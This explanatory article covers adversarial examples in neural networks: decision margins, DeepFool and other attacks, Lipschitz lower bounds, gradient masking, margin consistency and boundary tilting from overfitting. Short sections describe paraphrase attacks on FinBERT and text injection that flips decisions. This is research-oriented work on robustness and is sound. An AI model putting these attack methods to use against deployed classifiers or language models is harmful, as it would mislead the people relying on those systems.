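# Overfitting, decision boundaries and adversarial examples in neural networks

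## What are decision boundaries, margins, overfitting and adversarial examples?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Neural networks classify images very well, but someone can usually make an ordinary network return a wrong label by changing a picture slightly in a deliberately chosen direction. The changed picture, called an adversarial example, looks the same to a person as the original. Random noise of the same size seldom has this effect, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

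One explanation of the weakness is that networks overfit, meaning that they fit their training data too closely and draw the borders between classes in bad places. Judging that explanation requires a little geometry and a clear distinction between overfitting, memorisation and interpolation, terms that people in the debate often use interchangeably.

### Scores, boundaries and budgets

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs used in much of this research, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the same ideas with a two-dimensional example. A buyer wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour (0 for dark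 green, 1 for dark brown) and its softness (0 for rock hard, 1 for mushy). Each mango is a point in a square, and a classifier marks off the part of the square where it predicts "good".

For each input, a network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, define the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie. With only two classes, a single score f(x) is enough. The classifier predicts one class where f(x) is positive and the other where it is negative, and the boundary is where f(x) = 0. A linear classifier's boundary is a straight line in the mango square and a flat sheet (a hyperplane) in more dimensions, but a network's boundary can curve.

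An attacker starts from an input x and adds a change δ, whose size depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in x. Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the choice of norm is partly arbitrary. Changing one corner pixel and changing every pixel by the same amount are equally large in ℓ∞, but they don't look equally large to the eye. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change, in the stated norm, that the attacker may make. A usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in ℓ∞, which means each colour value may move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

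Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack within the budget changes its prediction on 60 of those 90. The attack success rate is 60 out of 90, or 67%. Robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under that attack, is 30%. Theorists usually work with adversarial error, the probability that the network misclassifies a new input or that some change within the budget would make it do so. This covers every permitted change, including those that a particular attack fails to find, so the 70% failure rate in the example is a lower bound on adversarial error, sampling error aside.

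### The margin

The margin of an input is the distance, in a stated norm, from that input to the nearest point of the decision boundary. If the margin is larger than ε, no change of size ε or less can alter the prediction, but if it is smaller, at least one such change will, even if an attacker doesn't find it.

For a linear classifier with two classes, f(x) = w·x + b, a short calculation gives the margin exactly. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, and the attacker wants to bring the score from w·x + b to zero with the smallest possible δ. In ℓ2 the best route runs at right angles to the boundary, along w, and each unit of movement shifts the score by ‖w‖₂, the length of w. In ℓ∞ the attacker pays only for the largest single change, and so may as well move every coordinate by that amount, each in whichever direction its weight makes useful. A unit of movement then shifts the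 score by ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. Hence:

margin = |w·x + b| / (dual norm of w)

The dual norm is ‖w‖₂ for distances in ℓ2 and ‖w‖₁ for distances in ℓ∞.

With w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), the score is 3 + 4 = 7. In ℓ2, the length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the margin is 7/5 = 1.4 and the nearest boundary point is (0.16, −0.12). In ℓ∞, the absolute values of the weights sum to 7, so the margin is 7/7 = 1, and lowering both coordinates by 1 reaches the boundary at (0, 0). The ℓ2 route lowers the second coordinate by 1.12, which exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 1, while the ℓ∞ route has an ℓ2 length of about 1.414, slightly more than the minimum of 1.4. Margins therefore can't be compared unless their norms are stated.

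Networks have no such formula, and computing their margins exactly is intractable in general. Researchers instead treat the network as linear near the input. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) puts the network's gradient (the rate at which the score changes with each input value) in place of w, takes the step that the linear formula prescribes, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the average change needed had an ℓ2 length of about 0.2% of the image's length. Such a search gives an upper bound on the margin, since a closer crossing may exist. One did in many cases. On a CIFAR-10 network, the median change that DeepFool found was 0.15 in ℓ2, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues reduced it to 0.10 on the same network by adding a step that turns the change towards the perpendicular to the boundary.

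### The logit gap is not a distance

The logit gap is the difference between the score of the predicted class and the next highest score. Many papers call it the "logit margin" or "output margin", but *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) warns that it and the margin in input space are "very different" despite the similar names.

In the linear example, multiplying w by ten raises the score at (1, 1) from 7 to 70, but the boundary doesn't move and the margin is still 1.4. With several classes, the class with the second-highest score may not be the one whose region is nearest. Suppose one class trails the top class by 2 points and the gap closes at 1 point per unit of movement, so its boundary is 2 units away. Another class trails by 3 points, but its gap closes at 3 points per unit, so its boundary is only 1 unit away. The logit gap is 2,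 but the nearest boundary is with the lower-scoring of these two classes, at a distance of 1.

In some networks, the logit gap and the margin nevertheless rank inputs in much the same order. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) found rank correlations of up to 0.86 between them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in networks trained to resist attacks, but the correlation was much weaker in two of the networks. A large logit gap is therefore at best indirect evidence of a large margin.

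### Overfitting, memorisation and interpolation

A model overfits when it fits accidents of its training sample in a way that makes it perform worse on new data. Suppose a mango buyer tries 40 mangoes, plots them by colour and softness, and draws a straight line to separate good from bad. The line sorts 36 of the 40 correctly, and about nine in ten later mangoes. A second buyer draws a winding curve that sorts 39 of the 40 correctly, but only eight in ten later mangoes. The curve overfits by bending around several mangoes that were bad only because somebody had dropped the crate, which colour and softness don't reveal.

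Sterkenburg and colleagues set out the textbook account of overfitting, which centres on the gap between the error rates on the training sample and on fresh inputs. The richer the set of boundaries a learner may choose from, the weaker the guarantee that the gap will be small. Many experimenters measure overfitting by this gap, including Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) in *SoK*, their survey of how defences affect other risks. The measure is convenient, but the gap is not quite the same thing as overfitting. A network with 100% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy has a wider gap than one with 90% on both, but it classifies new data better.

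A classifier has memorised a training example if it predicts that example's label correctly only because the example was in the training set. Suppose one of the 40 mangoes is good but belongs to a variety that stays green when ripe. A learner trained on all 40 labels it good, but the same learner trained on the other 39 labels it bad. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines a memorisation score as the probability of a correct prediction when the example is in the training set, minus the probability when it is left out, with both taken over the randomness of training. If those probabilities are 95% and 10%, the score is 0.85.

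Memorising the green mango helps with the next one of its kind. Feldman argues that when rare kinds make up much of the data, a learner has to memorise to come close to the best possible accuracy. It cannot tell a rare but useful example from a mislabelled one, so it memorises both. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by training 2,000 networks on random subsets that each held 70% of the data. About 32% of the training examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4%, compared with 2.6% for removing the same number at random. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising can still hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to more typical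 datasets.

Interpolation is fitting every training label exactly, including wrong ones. A buyer who gives each mango the label of the most similar mango in the sample interpolates automatically, because every mango in the sample is most similar to itself. Neural networks can interpolate too, even when the labels are unrelated to the inputs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and kept the training settings unchanged, and the networks still fitted the training set perfectly.

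Overfitting, interpolation and memorisation don't always occur together. In the mango example, the winding curve overfits without interpolating, because it misclassifies one mango. A line between two well-separated clusters of mangoes interpolates, but it memorises nothing if it would have classified each mango correctly without training on it. A model can also interpolate training data with some wrong labels and still predict well on new data, which is called benign overfitting.

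Much of the disagreement over attacks starts with how these terms are used. Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation together underlie the side effects of defences, and cite work in which memorised records lie closer to the decision boundary. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, complain that researchers define memorisation inconsistently and sometimes use it as a synonym for fitting. They report evidence that overfitting does not cause memorisation, and they class adversarial attacks among the risks with no obvious relation to memorisation. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because memorised records are training examples, and their distance from the boundary does not determine the distance of the new inputs that attackers usually care about.

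### From pockets of error to the overfitting account

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that tiny, deliberately computed changes to images made accurate image networks fail. They had no worked-out explanation, but guessed that the space of images contains pockets of error that, like the rational numbers, are so improbable that a test set almost never hits one, yet so dense that nearly every test image is close to one.

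Tanay and Griffin explain the comparison using a classifier meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It answers correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability one, so the classifier passes any random test. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so every input has an adversarial example next to it. The analogy shows that a classifier can have excellent test accuracy even when every input is close to an adversarial example. Tanay and Griffin object that it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

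Overfitting offers a reason. Put as a chain, the account makes four claims, and each can fail separately:

1. Training fits accidents of the sample, such as wrong labels or patterns that happen to go with a class in the training images only. High training accuracy does not establish this, because a network can fit its training set by learning things that are true of new images too.
2. Fitting the accidents moves the decision boundary away from where it would otherwise have been.
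3. The moved boundary lies near inputs the network has never seen. This asks for more than the previous claim, since a boundary might bend sharply around a few odd training examples and leave everything else at a comfortable distance.
4. Small perturbations therefore suffice to change predictions. Given short margins this is close to a matter of definition, provided that "short" means shorter than the budget and the attacker can find the way across.

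Early evidence was mixed on whether overfitting causes adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues doubted that it was the full explanation after testing their adversarial examples on networks trained on disjoint halves of the data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) reported that dropout and other generic regularisation (constraints meant to stop a model from fitting accidents) did not significantly reduce vulnerability. But Tanay and Griffin found that weak regularisation did produce strong adversarial examples in linear classifiers by rotating the boundary, an effect they named boundary tilting.

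## How does the margin determine whether an attack succeeds?

An attacker who always finds the shortest route across the decision boundary succeeds against a correctly classified input exactly when

margin ≤ ε

where ε is the perturbation budget and both sides use the same norm. If the two sides are equal, the attacker can just reach a tie between two classes, which the examples below count as a success.

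### The success rate as a distribution of margins

Across a test set, the attack success rate at budget ε is the share of correctly classified inputs whose margin is at most ε. As a function of ε, this share is the cumulative distribution function of those inputs' margins, F(ε). Robust accuracy at budget ε is the ordinary accuracy multiplied by 1 − F(ε).

The rule leaves out misclassified inputs because an attacker who pushes one across the boundary may correct the prediction, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

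The table below gives invented ℓ∞ margins, in units of 1/255, for ten images that two models both classify correctly.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 19 | 8 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 8 |

Counting the margins at or below each budget gives the success rates of a perfect attack:

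| Budget (in 1/255) | Success against A | Success against B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 30% | 20% |
| 8 | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 70% | 90% |
| 16 | 90% | 100% |

The models have the same mean margin, but at the usual budget of 8/255 the attack succeeds three times as often against A. At 10/255 it succeeds more often against B, because most of B's margins are just above 8. The mean can also change without affecting the success rate at a given budget. If the margin of image 10 under model A rose from 19 to 100, A's mean would double to about 16, but the success rate at 8/255 would still be 60%.

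Overfitting therefore makes attacks with a given budget ε easier only if it reduces margins from above ε to below it. A drop from 30/255 to 15/255 doesn't help an attacker with a budget of 8/255. Some researchers track average margins during training, but determining whether attacks have become easier also requires the distribution of margins.

In an ordinary network, nearly every margin may be shorter than 8/255, so that F(ε) is close to 100% at that budget. Ngnawé and colleagues note that margins may not be meaningful for such fragile models, since every input is vulnerable. Margins certainly can't distinguish vulnerable inputs from robust ones at 8/255. But if overfitting shortened a typical margin from 2/255 to 1/255, an experiment at 1/255 could detect the change, even though one at 8/255 would miss it.

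### Upper bounds and DeepFool

Exact margins are infeasible to compute for large networks, so researchers find upper and lower bounds instead. The size of any successful attack's perturbation is an upper bound on the margin. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) uses attacks to measure margins in this way.

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the ℓ2 version of DeepFool step by step. Let k be the class the network predicts for the original input, and xᵢ the point the search reaches after i steps.

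1. Compute the score of every class at xᵢ, and the gradient ∇f of each score.
2. For every class j other than k, estimate the distance to its boundary with k as |fⱼ − fₖ| / ‖∇fⱼ − ∇fₖ‖₂. This is the margin formula for a linear classifier, with the difference between two gradients in place of the weights.
3. Pick the class l with the smallest estimated distance.
4. Move to xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + δᵢ, where

   δᵢ = (|fₗ − fₖ| / ‖∇fₗ − ∇fₖ‖₂²) · (∇fₗ − ∇fₖ)

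5. If the network still predicts k, return to the first step. Otherwise stop, add up all the steps, and take the length of the total as the estimate of the margin.

The formula divides by the squared length of the gradient difference. Dividing by the length once converts the difference in scores into a distance, and dividing again scales the gradient difference to length 1, so that it supplies only a direction. If the boundary is perfectly flat, the first step lands exactly on it, and a slight extra push takes the input across.

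DeepFool's estimate of the margin can be wrong when the boundary is curved. For example, if the score f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1 separates two classes, the boundary is a circle of radius 1, and the point (0.5, 0) lies inside it with a margin of 0.5. The score at that point is −0.75 and the gradient is (1, 0), so DeepFool estimates a distance of 0.75/1 = 0.75 and moves to (1.25, 0). This new point is outside the circle, so the label has changed and the search stops with an estimate of 0.75. The estimate is too large because the score rises faster along the way than the gradient at the starting point suggests.

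When DeepFool found no small change that altered the network's prediction, Mickisch and colleagues added random noise to the image and tried again until an attack succeeded. This gave them a distance to the decision boundary for every image, but the distances for images that needed noise may be overestimates.

### Lower bounds from Lipschitz constants

A lower bound requires a guarantee about every direction at once. A Lipschitz constant provides one: it is a number L such that a function's output changes by at most L for each unit of movement in its input. If the logit gap can shrink by at most L per unit, then closing it takes a movement of at least

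logit gap / L

Inside the example's circle, the gradient's length is at most 2. The score starts 0.75 from zero, so the boundary is at least 0.75/2 = 0.375 away. The true margin, 0.5, is between this lower bound and DeepFool's estimate of 0.75.

The divisor in the lower bound depends on what L limits. A theorem in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) covers the case where L limits the ℓ2 length of the change in the whole list of scores. To change the prediction, the top score has to fall or a rival has to rise, and a change of total length r closes the gap most when it is split equally between the two. Each score then moves by r/√2, which closes the gap by √2·r, so the lower bound is the gap divided by √2·L. If L limits each score separately, both can move by the full amount, and the divisor is 2L. This agrees with a short proof in *FragileFlow*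 (2026) that a prediction holds as long as every score moves by less than half the gap. With a gap of 2 and L = 4, dividing by L, √2·L and 2L gives 0.5, about 0.35 and 0.25.

Finding the smallest valid L is intractable for large networks. A larger L is still valid, but an L that is a hundred times too large makes the bound a hundred times too small. Programs that verify robustness exactly are also limited by network size. Ngnawé and colleagues (2024) put the limit at about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes).

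These bounds also bracket the success rate. Suppose an attack overestimates each of model A's margins by 50%. At a budget of 8/255, it succeeds on four of the ten images. Suppose also that a Lipschitz bound gives half of each true margin. It then guarantees the safety of only one image, the one with a margin of 19. A perfect attack would succeed on 60% of the images, but from these two results an experimenter could conclude only that the rate is between 40% and 90%.

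### Masked gradients and ensembles of attacks

An attack can miss a nearby boundary. Most attacks follow gradients, and a gradient that is zero or misleading at the starting point doesn't show the attacker which direction to move. Researchers call this gradient masking. It lowers the measured success rate without changing the margins.

The fast gradient sign method moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction increases the network's loss. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and it grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class. For a two-class linear classifier with the usual loss, the gradient has length (1 − p)·‖w‖₂, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. If the weights (3, 4) from the earlier linear example are multiplied by ten, the input (1, 1) has a score of 70, and p falls short of 1 by about 4 × 10⁻³¹.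 Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1, so a program that computes 1 − p gets zero, and the attack leaves the input unchanged. With the original weights, the margin is the same, but the score is only 7 and the gradient is usable.

Burfitt and colleagues observed vanishing gradients when they trained networks for many epochs (passes through the training data) beyond the point of lowest test loss. At more and more points, the gradient became so small that the computer recorded it as zero, and the fast gradient sign method became much less effective there. These points were not close to the boundary, so the result doesn't clearly show an attack failing despite a short margin. It does matter for testing the overfitting account, because prolonged training can weaken a simple attack, and the network may then look more robust than it is.

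Defences can mask gradients too. If a program rounds each pixel to one of a few levels before classifying the image, most tiny changes have no effect on the scores, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A slightly larger change can still move a pixel to the next level and alter the prediction. Mickisch and colleagues observe that stronger attacks soon broke most published defences.

The usual precaution is to run several attacks that fail in different ways and count an input as robust only if all of them fail. AutoAttack is a standard ensemble of such attacks. If one attack succeeds on images 1, 2 and 3 of the ten, another on 2 and 4, and a third on 5 alone, the ensemble succeeds on five images, although no single attack succeeds on more than three. It helps to include some attacks that don't use gradients. These can try changes to the input and use the resulting scores to select those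 that bring it closer to a different label.

Ngnawé and colleagues measured robust accuracy in two ways at a perturbation budget of 8/255. First, they estimated margins by running FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, without a size limit. They counted the correctly classified images whose estimated margin exceeded the budget. Then they ran AutoAttack at that budget. Averaged over their networks, the two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. The margin rule predicts this close agreement. However, both figures come from attacks, so the comparison can't reveal adversarial examples that both attacks missed.

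Repeating a failed attack on more inputs doesn't solve this problem. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a formula that bounds an attack's success rate when it fails in all of n independent trials. After 100 failures, we can be 95% confident that this attack's success rate is below about 3%. The formula doesn't limit the success rate of a better attack.

### Why random noise seldom succeeds

Random changes to an input rarely alter the prediction, even when the margin is small. Mickisch and colleagues take this to mean that the boundary is close in a few directions and further away in most. When the boundary is nearly flat, a short calculation shows how much these distances differ.

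Let m be the ℓ2 margin and let n be a direction of length 1 that points straight at the boundary. Choose another direction u of length 1 at random. Travelling a distance t along u brings the input closer to the boundary by t·(u·n). The squares of u's d components add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the part of u that points along n has a typical size of 1/√d. To cover the distance m, the input has to travel about

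t ≈ √d · m

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard established this relation in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) for boundaries with little curvature. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.

Even random noise 55 times as long as the margin usually fails to push the input across a flat boundary. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and many others run nearly parallel to it, so noise of this length crosses only about 16% of the time. For noise ten times as long as the margin, the chance is below one in ten million. Real boundaries curve, and a long random step may enter the region of another class, so the factor of 55 is only a rough guide.

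The same relation holds, with a different ratio, for ℓ∞ budgets. Against a linear classifier, the best ℓ∞ attack changes the score by ε‖w‖₁. Moving every coordinate by ε in a random direction typically changes it by about ε‖w‖₂, because most of the changes cancel out. If all 3,072 weights have the same size, the attack's change is again about 55 times as large as the random one. If a single weight dominates, the two changes are nearly the same size, and the random one has nearly an even chance of moving the score in the right direction.

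Adversarial examples are much less stable than the images they start from. Mickisch and colleagues cite an experiment in which random distortions rarely changed the predictions for ordinary images but easily changed those for most examples made with the fast gradient sign method. Geometry may explain the difference, because if an attack leaves the input barely across a flat boundary, about half of all random directions lead back across it.

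A network can therefore classify noisy images accurately even if its margins are short, so noise tests can't replace attacks for testing whether overfitting has brought the boundary closer.

### Can the logit gap stand in for the margin?

Estimating a margin by attack takes many computations per image, whereas the logit gap comes from scores the network already computes. Ngnawé and colleagues asked when the gap is a good enough substitute. They call a network margin-consistent if ranking inputs by logit gap gives the same order as ranking them by margin.

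They prove that a threshold on the logit gap can separate vulnerable inputs from the rest at every budget if and only if this property holds. Suppose three images have margins of 4, 7 and 12 (in 1/255) and logit gaps of 0.5, 1.1 and 3. At a budget of 8/255, the first two are vulnerable, and any threshold between 1.1 and 3 separates them from the third. If the last two gaps were swapped, any threshold high enough to flag the image with margin 7 would also flag the image with margin 12, so no threshold would work at that budget. The same problem occurs at some budget ε whenever one input has a larger margin but a smaller logit gap than another.

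A Lipschitz constant does not guarantee that inputs with larger margins have larger gaps. If the gap has a Lipschitz constant of 10, inputs with margins of 1 and 2 may have gaps of up to 10 and 20. Gaps of 8 and 3 are within these limits, but the input with the smaller margin has the larger gap. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether real networks are margin-consistent.

The experiment covered 32 networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. All were adversarially trained, meaning that they learned from attacked inputs, and most came from RobustBench, a public collection. Ngnawé and colleagues used the FAB estimates for the 10,000 test images as margins and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the share of image pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.68 means that the rankings agree on 84% of pairs.

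In 30 of the networks, τ was at least 0.68. The two exceptions were trained with methods designed to enlarge margins directly, one by Ding and colleagues and one by Xu and colleagues. For these two, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network on 5,000 examples to predict the ranking of margins from the classifier's internal features. The table gives the results at a budget of 8/255. "Correct ordering" is the chance that a random vulnerable image gets a lower score than a random robust one; guessing would give 50%. "False alarms" is the share of robust images that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

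| Networks | Score | Kendall's τ | Correct ordering | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 networks | Logit gap | 0.68–0.85 | 93–98% | 12–33% |
| Ding and colleagues' method | Logit gap | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
| Ding and colleagues' method | Learned score | 0.57 | 88% | 51% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | Logit gap | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | Learned score | 0.62 | 94% | 33% |

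Margin consistency is separate from robustness. The network trained with Xu and colleagues' method had a robust accuracy of 64%, among the highest in the study, while a CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of only 37% had a τ of 0.75. High consistency makes it possible to estimate robust accuracy without attacking every image. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 randomly chosen images to set a threshold, then used the logit gaps of the other 9,500 to accurately estimate robust accuracy on the full test set.

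They suggest that the logit gap tracks the margin when the network's inner layers preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. They add that training long after a network fits its training set perfectly might weaken this relationship, because the internal features of each class tend to bunch together around a single point, which could erase information about distance. The overfitting account concerns networks trained to fit their data perfectly, so their logit gaps deserve particular caution.

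The detector also has an untested weakness. For one network the threshold was a gap of 11.04, and 99% of the adversarial examples found by FAB had gaps of at most 0.06, so the detector would have flagged them. But FAB searches for the nearest boundary crossing, where the gap is close to zero by definition. An attacker with some perturbation budget left could continue past the boundary until the gap was large again. Ngnawé and colleagues left such inputs to later research.

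A later paper by other researchers, *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), applies the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours. It repeats the warning that margins flag vulnerable inputs in robust models but are not very informative in networks without adversarial training. It remains unproven that logit gaps can replace margins in ordinary networks, where overfitting is the suspected cause of vulnerability.

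### Margins for text

Words can't be adjusted by small amounts the way pixels can, so budgets for text need another measure of size. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari target FinBERT, which labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They measure the size of a change with a second model, Sentence-BERT, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. An attacker may use any paraphrase within a distance η of the original, as measured by Sentence-BERT, and hopes to find one that moves FinBERT's internal representation across a boundary.

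Distance to the boundary in FinBERT's representation is a poor guide by itself, because permitted paraphrases move some sentences much further than others. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore define an attackability-adjusted margin:

Z = γ / s

Here γ is the distance from the sentence's representation to the boundary, and s is the furthest the attacker can move the representation towards the boundary per unit of budget, if both models are treated as linear near the sentence. A sentence with γ = 2 and s = 4 has Z = 0.5. Another with γ = 3 and s = 10 is further from the boundary but easier to attack, because its Z is 0.3. Under this linear approximation, an attack succeeds when Z is less than η, so the success rate is again a cumulative distribution function, this time of Z.

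They tested the measure on 185 sentences that FinBERT classified correctly, with up to 40 generated paraphrases for each. Z was good at ranking sentences by how easily they could be flipped. When they compared a sentence that at least one paraphrase within the median budget had flipped with a sentence that none had, Z was lower for the flipped sentence 91% of the time. But Z underestimated the budget needed for every sentence, because FinBERT's response levelled off where the linear approximation kept rising.

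The linear theory predicted that about 97% of sentences would be open to attack at the largest budgets. Searching four paraphrases per sentence found successful attacks on about 11% of sentences, searching 25 found them on 31%, and searching all of them found them on 39%. Part of the gap between 39% and 97% exists because the theory overestimates vulnerability. But the paraphrases also left most of the useful direction unexplored, so the 39% depends on the paraphrase generator as well as on FinBERT.

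In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) measured the margin as a gap between probabilities rather than a distance. They found that injected text succeeded in all 13 cases where the initial margin was small, and in 5 of the other 497.

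## How can a boundary classify the data correctly and still run close to it?

In an ordinary image network, almost every test image is a tiny step from the decision boundary, yet few test images are on the wrong side of it. Both can be true if images vary a lot in some directions of input space and hardly at all in others. The boundary can then run close to the data in a direction where natural images barely vary, so only an attacker will push an image across it.

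Image collections have roughly this shape. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, sorted the directions of CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional space by how much the images vary along them. The top 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, and the top 216 for 95%.

Researchers disagree about what brings the boundary so close. Tanay and Griffin blame overfitting, but later geometric accounts manage without it.

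### Tilting a flat boundary

Tanay and Griffin analyse linear classifiers, starting with the nearest-centroid classifier. It averages the training images of each class to get a centroid, then gives every input the label of the closer centroid. Its boundary is flat, halfway between the centroids and perpendicular to the line that joins them. The deviation angle of any other linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector and that line.

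To measure how easily an attack succeeds, Tanay and Griffin reflect one centroid, i, in the classifier's boundary. The reflection, m, has the same score as i but with the opposite sign. If m coincides with the other centroid, j, the attack has had to turn an average member of one class into an average member of the other. If m is right next to i, a tiny change was enough. They define adversarial strength as

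s = arctan(‖j − m‖ / ‖i − m‖)

When the boundary passes through the midpoint between the centroids, s equals the deviation angle. Suppose the centroids are 10 units apart. With no deviation, each centroid is 5 units from the boundary. With a deviation of 60°, each is 5 × cos 60° = 2.5 units from it, so m is 5 units from i and about 8.7 units from j. The arctangent of 8.7/5 is about 60°, which matches the deviation angle.

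A large deviation need not cost much accuracy. Tanay and Griffin give a formula for data with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Let v be the variance along a direction that the classifier relies on, and v_low the variance along a direction in which the data barely vary. Let θ be the angle by which the weight vector leans towards the low-variance direction. Tilting the boundary from θ₁ to θ₂ changes this share of the predictions:

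(1/π) · [arctan(√(v_low/v) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_low/v) · tan θ₁)]

In the example, v is 1 and v_low is 10⁻⁶, so the square root is 0.001. The boundary tilts from 9° to 81°, and the tangents of these angles are 0.16 and 6.31. Multiplying the tangents by 0.001 and taking arctangents gives about 0.0002 and 0.0063. Dividing the difference by π shows that the tilt changes 0.2% of predictions.

The margins shrink much more. A typical input's distance from the boundary is nearly proportional to cos θ, so typical distances fall to about 16% of what they were (cos 81° / cos 9° ≈ 0.16). The table extends the calculation to other angles, starting from a tilt of 10%.

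| Tilt, as a share of a right angle | Predictions changed | Typical distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.03% | 72% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 16% |
| 99% | 2% | 1.6% |
| 99.9% | 18% | 0.2% |

An input that would be 1 unit from an untilted boundary is only 0.156 units from one tilted by 81°, and the shortest route to the tilted boundary runs almost entirely along the low-variance direction. The attack moves the input about 0.154 units in that direction, which is 154 standard deviations of the data. A test set won't contain such an input by chance, so test accuracy doesn't reflect this vulnerability.

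If the data don't vary at all in some direction, a linear classifier's weight vector can tilt towards that direction by any angle below 90 degrees without changing the predictions on the data. The boundary can therefore lie as close to the data as one likes without losing accuracy. But an untilted boundary would classify the data just as well, so this doesn't explain why training would produce a tilted one.

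### Overfitting by tilting

Tanay and Griffin ran two experiments with support vector machines (SVMs) to look for the cause. A linear SVM finds the flat boundary that is as far as possible from the closest training points.

They first created two classes of images, each 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images per class found the nearest-centroid boundary and classified new images perfectly. To reach the boundary, an attacker had to turn the right half grey, which looks halfway between the classes to a person too. This linear classifier had no adversarial examples, although Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that linear behaviour is enough to cause them.

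Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise but kept their labels. Nothing in a pure-noise image reveals its class, so the best possible error rate was 2.5%. They trained two SVMs on this data:

- A soft-margin SVM may leave some training images on the wrong side of the boundary, at a cost. It had a training error of 2.2% and a deviation angle of 0.032 of a right angle, about 3°.
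- A hard-margin SVM has to put every training image on the correct side. It had a training error of 0% and a deviation angle of 0.97 of a right angle, about 87°.

If the hard-margin boundary still passed midway between the centroids, they were only about 5% as far from it as from the nearest-centroid boundary. The changes needed to cross it were barely perceptible and looked like noise. All four claims of the overfitting account hold here. The SVM fitted accidents of the sample, which moved the boundary close to ordinary images as well as the corrupted ones, so small changes altered the predictions.

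It may seem odd that a method designed to maximise distance from the boundary produced such short distances. The reason is that the SVM maximises the smallest distance, and a few awkward points can determine it. Suppose the data vary widely along x and very little along z, and the training set has four points:

| Point (x, z) | Class | Distance with an upright boundary | Distance with the hard-margin boundary |
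|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | A | 10 | 0.095 |
| (−10, 0) | B | 10 | 0.095 |
| (−0.5, 0.1) | A | 0.5, on the wrong side | 0.095 |
| (0.5, −0.1) | B | 0.5, on the wrong side | 0.095 |

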